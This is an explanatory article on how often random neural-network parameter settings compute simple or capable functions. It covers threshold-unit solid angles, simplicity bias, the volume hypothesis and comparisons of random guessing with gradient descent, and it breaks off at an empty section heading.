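# How Common Capable Behavior Is in the Parameter Spaces of Neural Networks

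## Parameter space and what density means

The density of a behavior in a neural network's parameter space is the probability that a randomly drawn setting of the network's parameters produces that behavior. Researchers have computed or estimated such probabilities for toy networks, image classifiers, and parameter settings near those of pretrained language models with billions of parameters. These probabilities are relevant to how much searching training has to do to find a capable network, and therefore to whether a dangerous ability could appear without much training.

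### Networks, parameters and functions

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds another number called a bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as "output +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise". The weights and biases of all the units are the network's parameters. With the wiring fixed, each version of the network is specified by a list of parameter values. That list is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. Parameter space has three dimensions for a single unit with two inputs (two weights and a bias) and billions for a large language model.

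*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each parameter setting to the input-output function the network computes with it. Many settings lead to the same function. For instance, doubling every parameter of the unit above never changes the sign of its total. Some functions take up more of the parameter space than others, and in larger networks the functions with large shares tend to have short descriptions. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

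Training starts from a random point in parameter space, with each weight drawn from an initialization distribution, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve) or a uniform distribution over some interval. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. Each step calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does the same with a small random batch of data at each step. Density is a property of the whole parameter space rather than of the single path that training takes through it.

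### Density, draws and bits

In symbols, density is

p = Pr(the behavior of a drawn network meets the standard).

The density of capable behavior is defined only after someone chooses a distribution to draw parameters from and a standard for success. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that an unbounded space has no uniform distribution, so "most parameter settings" means nothing there by itself. Ordinary volume doesn't work either, because Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found regions of similar behavior with infinite volume. In one set of digit images, for example, several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the network's answers. Measuring by the initialization distribution keeps every region's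 share finite.

Standards also vary. Scherlis and Belrose use a loose standard and a strict one. The loose standard requires low loss across a dataset. The strict one requires the drawn network's output probabilities to stay very close to those of a particular reference network, so it rules out a network that does equally well in a different way.

The simplest way to obtain the behavior is guess and check, which means drawing settings at random until one meets the standard. Each draw succeeds with probability p. The average number of draws, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the first draw always happens and, with probability 1 − p, it fails and the search starts over. Hence E = 1/p. The chance that N independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small and N equals 1/p, the chance of success is about 63%. Raising it to 95% takes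 roughly three times as many draws.

The same arithmetic limits what sampling can measure. If N draws produce no successes, we can rule out only densities above about 3/N at 95% confidence. Ten billion failures are therefore compatible with a density of either one in ten billion or zero.

Densities for large networks are so small that they are most conveniently written as logarithms. If a behavior has density p, then −log₂ p is the number of bits of selection needed to find it. A density of 1/2 takes one bit, 1/1,024 takes ten, and each further bit doubles the expected number of draws. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the same calculation for optimization in general in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). In his version, p is the fraction of all possible outcomes, under some stated measure, that are at least as good as the one achieved.

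### A threshold unit worked out exactly

The single unit sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b) is small enough that we can compute the density of every function exactly. Each input is +1 or −1, and we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). There are four possible inputs, so a function is a list of four signs, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such lists.

For each input, the settings that make the total exactly zero form a plane through the origin of the three-dimensional parameter space. Crossing that plane flips the unit's answer on that input and on no other. The four planes are

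- w₁ + w₂ + b = 0
- w₁ − w₂ + b = 0
- −w₁ + w₂ + b = 0
- −w₁ − w₂ + b = 0

Together they cut the space into 14 cones with their tips at the origin, one for each function the unit can compute. Each cone corresponds to one face of a cuboctahedron, the solid left after cutting the corners off a cube through the midpoints of its edges. It has six square faces and eight triangular ones.

A cone through a square face contains the settings in which one parameter outweighs the other two combined. If b > |w₁| + |w₂|, the unit always outputs +1. If w₁ > |w₂| + |b|, it copies x₁. Since the dominant parameter can be positive or negative, the six square cones give the two constant functions and the four functions of one variable: x₁, x₂ and their negations. In the triangular cones, no parameter outweighs the other two combined, and the signs of the three parameters determine the function. The setting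 (1, 1, −1) gives AND, which outputs +1 only when both inputs are +1, and (1, 1, 1) gives OR. The other six triangular cones give AND and OR with one or both inputs negated.

A vector of three independent standard Gaussians is equally likely to point in any direction, so the density of a function is its cone's solid angle, the share of a sphere around the origin that the cone covers. Permuting the three parameters or flipping their signs only rearranges the four planes, so all the squares are equal and all the triangles are equal, and it is enough to calculate the solid angle of one triangle. The planes that bound a triangular cone meet in pairs at an angle of arccos(1/3), about 70.5°. On a sphere of radius 1, a triangle's area is the sum of its angles minus π, so each triangle covers 3·arccos(1/3) − π ≈ 0.551 of the sphere's total area of 4π ≈ 12.566, or 4.39%. The eight triangles together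 cover 35.1%, and the six squares split the remaining 64.9% equally, at 10.82% each.

| Functions | Number | Density of each | Average draws | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 10.82% | 9.2 | 3.21 |
| One variable | 4 | 10.82% | 9.2 | 3.21 |
| AND/OR type | 8 | 4.39% | 22.8 | 4.51 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 | no limit | infinite |

XOR outputs +1 when its two inputs differ and −1 when they agree. For the two cases where the inputs agree, the unit would need w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b < 0, and adding these gives b < 0. For the two cases where they differ, it would need w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. Since b can't be both negative and positive, no setting of the weights and bias computes XOR. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that no setting computes its negation.

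For comparison, four fair coin flips would produce any particular one of the sixteen functions with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses the general form of this baseline, 1/2ⁿ for n binary labels. Even before training, the unit's wiring alone makes the constant functions more likely than the baseline and AND less likely.

The probabilities in the table depend on the distribution from which the parameters are drawn. If each parameter is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the squares fall to 1/12 (8.3%) each and the triangles rise to 1/16 (6.25%) each. If b is fixed at zero, the four one-variable functions have probability 25% each, and AND has probability zero. As the spread of b grows, each constant function approaches 50%, and AND approaches zero. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards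 Boolean functions with low entropy*, observed the same limit in a unit with seven inputs: as they widened the distribution of the bias, the probability that the unit output 0 on every input approached 1/2.

The standard for success matters at least as much, and a density means almost nothing without it. If success means computing AND correctly on at least three of the four inputs, the density rises from 4.4% to 36.8%, because the constant −1, x₁ and x₂ each get three right. The same looser standard raises the density for XOR from zero to 17.5%, because four of the AND/OR-type functions differ from XOR on a single input.

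### Existence, density and ease of finding

Whether a capable setting exists depends on the architecture. One threshold unit cannot compute XOR, but Mingard and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer (units between input and output) of 2^(n−1) units of a common type can compute every function of n two-valued inputs. For two inputs, two hidden units are enough. The share of functions that a single threshold unit can compute drops quickly as inputs are added, from 14 of 16 with two inputs to 104 of 256 with three. Nobody has an exact count of these functions for an arbitrary number of inputs, according to *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026).

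Settings with a given property can exist and still have zero density. For example, infinitely many settings have b exactly equal to zero, but a Gaussian draw lands on one with probability zero because they form a flat sheet with no thickness. A proof that some setting of a network performs a task is therefore no evidence that random draws would ever produce such a setting.

How easy a function is to find depends on the search method as well as on the parameter space. Guess and check needs about 23 draws to find AND. Gradient descent on the number of wrong answers does far worse, because a small change in the parameters nearly always leaves all four answers the same, so the slope is zero and the parameters don't move. With a smooth loss, gradient descent can find AND in one step. Suppose the loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the four inputs, where s is the unit's total and y is the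 desired output. If all parameters start at zero, the first step is in the direction of the sum of y·(x₁, x₂, 1). For AND this sum is (2, 2, −2), and a step of any size in that direction gives a setting that computes AND. The same holds for the other thirteen functions, common or rare. For XOR the sum is (0, 0, 0), so the parameters never move.

Density therefore limits how hard a behavior can be to find, but not how easy. If a behavior has density p, random sampling finds it after 1/p draws on average, so a high density makes it easy to obtain for anyone who can test for it with little effort. A low density means that blind guessing will fail, but it doesn't show how fast a better search would succeed. Yudkowsky made this distinction about his own measure when a reader objected that it would give two equally high peaks the same score, even if one stood alone and the other was hidden among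 many lower hills. He answered that he was only integrating over a measure, and that one kind of search can get stuck where another succeeds at once.

### Where researchers measure density

The most direct measurement covers all of parameter space. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion parameter settings of a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and counted how often each function came up. As with the cones, a function's density is the total probability of all the settings that produce it.

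Other work measures density only among the settings that fit given data. Suppose the training data for the threshold unit consist of two labels, +1 for the input (1, 1) and −1 for (−1, −1). The four functions that fit both labels are AND, OR, x₁ and x₂, which together have a density of 30.4%. AND and OR each fill 14.4% of that region, and x₁ and x₂ each fill 35.6%. Fitting the data takes 1.72 bits of selection and singling out AND from the remaining functions takes 2.79, which add up to the 4.51 in the table. The guess-and-check method samples from this region directly, because it discards every draw that misses a label. The volume hypothesis claims that settings which also do well on new data fill most of such a region. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) test it in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* by estimating how parameter settings are distributed jointly over training accuracy and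 test accuracy.

The remaining place is the neighborhood of a pretrained model, a network that has already been through long training on broad data. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every parameter of such a model θ and define solution density as

δ(m) = Pr[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where s is the score on a task and m is the required gain. In their density measurements σ is 0.005. They call a neighborhood where successes are vanishingly rare a needle in a haystack, and one crowded with them a thicket.

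Densities from these three places measure different things, and they can differ greatly for the same behavior. The threshold unit computes AND in only 4.4% of the whole space, but when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the setting (1, 1, −1), it still computes AND in all but about one draw in 80 million. Gan and Isola's definition also scores each draw against the model at the center, so a high δ(m) means that improvements on that model are common nearby. δ(m) does not account for the selection it took to reach that model.

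## What randomly drawn networks compute

In the threshold unit above, each constant function and each function that copies a single input was about two and a half times as likely as AND. Algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, gives a reason to expect that simpler functions are also more likely in much larger networks.

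### The coding theorem and a weaker bound

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and halt. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings are not much longer than the shortest program that prints them. No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x.

Suppose the computer reads its program from a stream of coin flips, in a programming language where no valid program is the beginning of another. A particular program of L bits then comes up with probability 2^(−L). Let m(x) be the total probability that the computer prints x. The coding theorem of Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin states that

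2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c),

where c depends on the computer but not on x. The left half is easy, since the shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)). The right half is less obvious: all the longer programs for x together can raise its probability by no more than a constant factor. Simple strings are therefore common, and common strings are simple.

A list of network weights is not a program in a general-purpose language, and only the right half of the theorem has a counterpart for networks. This counterpart holds for any computable map with 2^n equally likely inputs. Let P(x) be the share of inputs that lead to output x. Anyone who knows the map and n can run the map on every input, tabulate the shares, and give each output a code word of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so that common outputs get short ones. The map, n and the code word together specify x, so K(x) is at most log₂(1/P(x))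 + K(map) + K(n) plus a constant. Rearranging gives an upper bound on P(x) that halves with each extra bit of K(x).

Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a practical version of this ceiling to neural networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

The map now takes parameter settings to functions. P(f) is the density of the function f under the initialization distribution. K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. A rough estimate of a is log₂ of the number of functions the network can compute, divided by the highest complexity among them.

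The map has to meet five conditions. Its description must be short compared with that of a typical output. It must have far more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can receive a larger share of the inputs than others, and it must have a large number of outputs. It must be nonlinear. It must also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which have short programs but look complex to any practical measure. Networks meet the first condition once they have enough binary inputs, because the description of the map grows like the logarithm of the number of binary inputs n, while a typical function of those inputs takes 2^n bits to write down.

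A function of seven inputs, though, can be written out in only 128 bits, which is shorter than almost any program that evaluates a network, so the theory guarantees very little at that size. Mingard and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. They also acknowledged that nobody fully understood why the bound worked so well for small systems and computable measures of complexity.

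The bound is also only an upper limit, so a network that gave every function the same density would satisfy it. The bound gives the expected direction of any bias, but establishing whether a network is biased at all requires sampling or a separate proof.

### Seven inputs, 2^128 functions

Seven binary inputs can take 128 combinations of values, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 such functions. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In the 2018 experiment, many functions came up repeatedly. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the density of the r-th most common one was close to 1/(128 ln 2 · r), a form of Zipf's law with no fitted parameters.

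| Rank of function | Density from the fitted law | Average draws to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 89 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^−5 | 89,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10^−8 | 89 million |
| 2^64 | 6 × 10^−22 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| 2^128 (last) | 3 × 10^−41 | 3 × 10^40 |

Only the first three rows fall within the range the counts cover. Ten billion draws can detect densities down to about 10^−10, which corresponds to a rank near 100 million under the law. The remaining rows are extrapolated across about thirty orders of magnitude.

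The researchers scored complexity with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm scans the 128-bit string and counts the new words it stores. The score is the average count from a forward and a backward scan, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. The two constant strings score 7 by definition. The string 010101…, which represents the function that copies the last input, takes three words in each direction and scores 21. Every high-frequency function had a low score. The pattern also held for other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function. Changing the parameter distribution had little effect on the ranking curve.

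A typical draw still does not compute a simple function. Under the fitted law, each doubling of the rank adds the same total probability, 1/128. About half of all draws therefore compute one of the 10^19 most common functions, and the rest compute functions that each have a density of about 10^−21 or lower. Any one simple function is far more likely than any one complex function, but there are so many more complex functions that together they take up much of the space.

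The 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues proves that a single threshold unit with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. The proof assumes that the unit has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and no bias term, and that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged. Under these conditions, the number of input combinations for which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1.

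In the proof, the sizes of the weights are drawn first and their signs second. With two inputs, suppose the first weight is larger in size. If both weights are positive, the unit outputs 1 on 01, 10 and 11. If only the first is positive, it outputs 1 on 10 and 11. If only the second is positive, it outputs 1 on 01 alone, and if both are negative, it never outputs 1. The four sign patterns are equally likely and give four different values of T, so each value has probability 1/4. The general proof shows that the values of T are equally likely for any number of inputs.

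Only one function has T = 0, so that function gets the entire 2^(−n). With seven inputs its density is 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 if all functions were equally likely. Each value of T near the middle also has probability 1/128, but it is split among many functions. The paper calls functions with nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s low-entropy functions, and the theorem shows that such functions are individually more likely on average. Functions with the same entropy can also differ in density. Among functions with T = 64, which all have the maximum entropy, the seven most common were the ones that copy a single input.

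Adding layers strengthens the bias toward low entropy. Most of these experiments use ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Mingard and colleagues prove that adding a ReLU layer to an infinitely wide network without bias terms never raises the average entropy. In their simulations with many layers, the probability of each of the two constant functions approached 1/2.

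### Ordered and chaotic regimes

In the 2018 work, the researchers couldn't switch off the simplicity bias to see what difference it made. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken it. Their networks had the same seven inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, which use an S-shaped function to squeeze any total into the range from −1 to 1. They varied σ_w, the standard deviation of the weights (scaled for the width of the layer), from 1 to 8, and took 10^8 draws.

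σ_w controls whether small differences between inputs shrink or grow as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies a small difference by roughly σ_w times the slope of tanh, which is at most 1. When σ_w is 0.5, the difference at least halves at every layer, and after ten layers less than a thousandth of it is left. This is called the ordered regime, and different inputs become nearly the same by the last layer. When σ_w is well above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences grow and two similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs. σ_w has little effect on ReLU networks, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number rescales a ReLU network's output without changing its sign (bias terms aside).

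At σ_w = 1, the distribution over functions looked much like that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias toward simple functions was weaker, but the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Since the average density is only 3 × 10^−39, such a function would appear in roughly one draw in 30 trillion, which makes functions that were common at σ_w = 1 practically impossible to find by guessing.

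Draws at σ_w = 8 mostly gave complex functions despite the factor of 10^25. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has a density proportional to 2^(−αK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, the growth in number cancels the fall in density and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what the researchers saw at σ_w = 1. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 100 are together 32 times as likely as functions of complexity 50, and with α = 0.5 they are about 34 million times as likely.

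The difference persisted after training. When the target function was simple, σ_w = 8 networks trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations made considerably more errors on the other 64 than σ_w = 1 networks did. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues take this as evidence that trained networks keep the bias of random draws, because they think SGD acts roughly like random sampling among the parameter settings that fit the data.

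### Which architectures have the bias

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, also computes mostly simple functions when its weights are random. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They measured complexity by sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. For 20-bit strings, the length they used most, sensitivity is 0 for a constant function, 0.05 for copying one bit, about 0.18 for reporting whether more than half the bits are 1, about 0.5 for a function picked uniformly at random, and 1 for parity (whether the number of 1s is odd).

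When the weights came from wide distributions, either uniform between −10 and 10 or Gaussian with standard deviation 10, the transformers were heavily concentrated at very low sensitivity, much more so than the LSTMs. Even these LSTMs were below the sensitivity of a random function, which is 0.5. With the smaller weights that people use in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

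Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural Redshift* that the bias toward simplicity comes from particular components, not from neural networks as such. They drew random networks with two continuous inputs, evaluated each one on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a grayscale picture. They measured the picture's fine detail using the frequencies of the waves needed to build it, the order of the polynomials needed, and its compressibility. The three measures largely agreed.

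Nearly all random ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units gave more intricate pictures as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every type of unit. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers in transformers do, increased complexity. Layer width made no difference.

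The size of the bias terms made no difference either. This is compatible with the 2019 finding that widely spread biases lead to constant functions, because the two results were measured differently. Adding a constant to a network's output makes the whole picture lighter or darker without changing its detail. If the output is thresholded to give a yes or no, the same shift can put every point on one side of the threshold, making the function constant.

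Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its units are fixed sine waves, and its parameters set how much of each wave to include and where it starts. With randomly drawn parameters, it produces pictures that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it doesn't generalize, so it has almost no practical use. A network can therefore be designed without the simplicity bias, but the designs that have remained in use have it.

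### From simple to capable

These results, sometimes summed up as "most of parameter space is simple", don't support the conclusion that capable networks are common, even though real-world tasks tend to have regularities that a simple function can capture.

The simplest functions do nothing useful. The most common draws in the Boolean experiments were constants and near-constants, and a bias toward giving the same answer every time, which grows with depth, is not a bias toward competence. Low sensitivity doesn't indicate competence either, since a transformer that ignores its input scores a perfect 0. Teney and colleagues also gave untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had each continue for 100 tokens. Over 1,000 such sequences, the output was more compressible than random text would be, but it was repetitive and far from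 competent writing.

A second problem is that many functions that are simple, in the sense of having a short program, don't have large volumes in a network's parameter space. The coding theorem for a universal computer links simplicity and high probability in both directions, but the bound for networks implies only that functions with large volumes are simple. XOR takes a few characters in any programming language, but it has zero volume in a single threshold unit because no parameter setting computes it. Similarly, a fairly short program can add N to its input, where N is the running time of the longest-running nine-state Turing machine that eventually halts, but a network that did this would have to be larger than the observable universe.

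In online discussions of the Oxford group's papers, researchers repeatedly objected that "functions with low Kolmogorov complexity fill most of the space" was misleading, because the measured volumes track only some ways of compressing a function. The group agreed that it had shown only that large volume implies simplicity, and gave its own counterexample to the converse, which was copying a binary number from input to output. The program is trivial, but an ordinary network has no compact way to represent the rule "output bit n equals input bit n" for all n at once. A network trained only on odd numbers doesn't reliably copy even ones.

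The critics also questioned the use of Boolean functions. Most tasks that people care about have continuous inputs, where it matters how close two inputs are, and turning them into bit strings can lose that information. The authors replied that they had to make the functions discrete in order to count them. They argued that different complexity measures usually rank functions similarly, so a result that holds for several measures probably holds for the best one, whether or not that is Lempel-Ziv complexity. The critics answered that measures that give similar results for an object may give different results once it is translated into another form. Teney and colleagues' results partly support the authors, since they found the bias with continuous inputs and with measures that account for closeness. These results also make it harder to treat the bias as a general law about short programs.

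In their modular arithmetic task, a network receives several whole numbers and has to say whether the remainder of their sum, after division by M, is at most M/2. The program is equally short for M = 10, 7 and 4, but with a smaller M the answer flips more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10. For the smaller values, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other kinds of units learned all three versions after the researchers tuned the scale of the units' inputs. Program length therefore can't explain the difference in results, but how easily the architecture could express the function did vary.

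Under the bound, guess and check is very unlikely to find a specific function that needs a long description. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits has a density of at most 2^(−1,000), or about 10^−301. But this limit applies to one exact function, and a standard of capable behavior usually accepts a great many. Their densities add up, and neither the bound nor the Boolean experiments establish how large the total is.

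## Random networks that fit the training data

Random draws often produce constant functions, which are useless as classifiers, but no constant function can fit a training set with two different labels. Among the networks that do fit, simplicity bias might favor those that also label new examples correctly.

### The volume hypothesis

Let F be the set of parameter settings that fit the training data, and G the set that do well on new data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines the volume of a set as its probability under the initialization distribution P, conditional on fitting the training data. The volume hypothesis is that P(G | F) is close to 1.

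Guess and check draws from exactly this conditional distribution. Let q = P(F) be the chance that one draw fits. The procedure stops at draw t with a network in G if the first t − 1 draws don't fit and draw t is in both F and G, which has probability (1 − q)^(t−1) · P(G and F). Summing over all t gives P(G and F)/q, which is P(G | F). The number of failed draws affects how long the search takes but not the kind of network it returns. Researchers can therefore test the volume hypothesis by running guess and check many times and measuring how well the resulting networks do on new data.

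Whether these networks generalize well also depends on the standard of comparison. A typical random network that fits the training data can do far better than chance and still do far worse than a trained network, and most of the dispute is about the comparison with trained networks. Pakman and colleagues add that generalization depends on the test data as well as the training set. They therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not as an explanation in its own right.

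### Why log(1/p) examples are enough

Suppose a target function produced the labels, and a randomly drawn network computes that function with probability p. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guess and check generalizes once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than log(1/p).

A draw that computes the target fits every training set, so guess and check needs at most 1/p draws on average. Now take a bad network, one that mislabels at least a fraction ε of new inputs. It fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). Among 1/p draws, the expected number of bad networks that fit anyway is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p. This is tiny when N is well above ln(1/p)/ε. The full proof has to deal with the fact that the number of draws is itself random, and it gives the condition

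N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Because the condition depends on the logarithm of the density, even a very rare target requires relatively few examples. A target with density 2^(−1,000) is too rare to find by random guessing, but the condition requires only about 7,000 examples for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Halving the density doubles the expected number of draws but adds only about seven examples.

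The theorem is useful only if p is not too small, and Buzaglo and colleagues give a reason why p might be large enough. Suppose a narrow network, the teacher, computes the target. A wider network computes the same function whenever some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest are switched off, and the weights going into a switched-off unit can take any value. For example, suppose a network has 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, each unit has a scaling parameter that can switch it off, and each parameter takes one of four values. Its 23,002 parameters amount to 46,004 bits. If a teacher with ten hidden units exists, log₂(1/p) is at most 4,424 bits.

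Nobody knows whether real tasks have such teachers. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, has an error of roughly 30% on the ImageNet photo collection. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would account for this error if a teacher with an eighth of ResNet18's channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters could produce the labels. They point out that standard training might not find that teacher even if it exists.

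Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, uses the same argument for random trees of AND and OR gates. If the smallest tree for a function of n variables has L gates, a random tree computes the function with probability at least ¼ · (1/8n)^L. For a million black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, Berchenko estimates, ignoring constants, that guess and check avoids overfitting for functions of up to on the order of 350,000 gates. Including the constants and requiring 90% accuracy lowers the limit to about 12,000 gates. At that limit, the bound on the number of draws is above 10^45,000, so the theorem describes the result of a search that is too long to complete in practice.

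### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

In Bayesian statistics, P is the prior, and P conditional on the training data is the posterior. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether SGD finds each function about as often as a draw from the posterior would. They trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images, which leaves 2^100 ≈ 10^30 possible functions.

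Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior. In both cases, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. They concluded that the parameter-function map is the main reason networks generalize, and that the choice of optimizer has second-order effects.

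The figure of 10^30 makes this agreement look more surprising than it is. The researchers also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 separate error rates. Two methods that are both about 98% accurate and tend to make errors on the same images will agree on the most common functions. The second-order effects are not always small. With another optimizer, Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

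The agreement also depended on clean labels. When the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, the average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's.

Guess and check is not feasible with 10,000 examples, so Mingard and colleagues used Gaussian processes to approximate random networks. The main weakness is that the two match exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide, and their networks had 1,024 units per layer.

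### Guess and check against gradient descent

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues repeatedly drew a network's weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until it classified every training example correctly. They also tried other methods that don't use gradients. The resulting networks generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD, and the researchers concluded that the special properties of gradient descent were not needed to explain generalization.

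In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein reran the comparison and came to the opposite conclusion. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and the same initial weight range of −1 to 1, they also got nearly equal test accuracies of 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they used the standard initialization, which has smaller weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% and guess and check's did not change.

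Large starting weights hurt SGD because they make the network's outputs large. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss is close to zero, the gradients almost vanish and training stops with the decision boundary still close to some of the examples. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because the scale of the weights doesn't affect a ReLU network's classifications.

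Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the data lowers its loss without changing any answer, so a fair comparison has to cancel out the scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the weight matrices' norms and found that wider random networks generalized better at the same normalized loss. Peleg and Hein argued that this product is a poor estimate of how steeply the output can change, and that the error depends on width. When they instead divided by the steepest slope they could measure on the training and test images, wider networks generalized worse.

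They therefore relied mostly on plain test accuracy. Wider networks did better after SGD, but guess and check gave about the same accuracy at every width, apart from a slight gain in one case. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and no better with SGD. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly, and SGD improved nearly all of them. So in these experiments, the networks that generalize best fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

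The experiments were very small because guessing takes so many tries. Peleg and Hein used two classes at a time and at most 32 training images. With two classes, random labels would match 32 given ones only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

### Width and depth

Alexander and colleagues chose to study matrix factorization because they wanted a setting where they could prove results. In this setting, the product of a network's weight matrices has to match an unknown matrix. The training data are weighted sums of the unknown matrix's entries. There are too few sums to determine the matrix on their own, so they also assume that it has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, for example, all rows are multiples of one another, so if the first row is (2, 4) and the second is (3, ?), the missing entry has to be 6.

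The first theorem covers linear networks and others with an antisymmetric activation function, such as tanh. As the width k increases, the chance that a fitting network generalizes approaches the chance for a network drawn without looking at the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k. This happens because the entries of a very wide random network's matrix behave like independent Gaussian variables, so fixing three of them gives no information about the fourth. Earlier work had already proved that gradient descent generalizes in one such case, a linear network of depth two, so the theorem provided the first formal proof that guess and check can generalize worse than gradient descent.

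Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so a deep random network that matches the data almost always fills in the 6. For linear networks and a target of rank one, Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of failure shrinks like 1/d at depth d. The result assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, and that the product is rescaled so it doesn't shrink or grow with depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted.

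The width theorem is compatible with the narrow-teacher result. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues also weakens as the network gets wider, and their main theorem is about yes-or-no labels and weights that can be exactly zero. The depth theorem's implications for ordinary networks are less clear, since a bias toward rank one helps only when the target has rank one, and deeper networks did worse in Peleg and Hein's image experiments.

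### Estimating volumes without guessing

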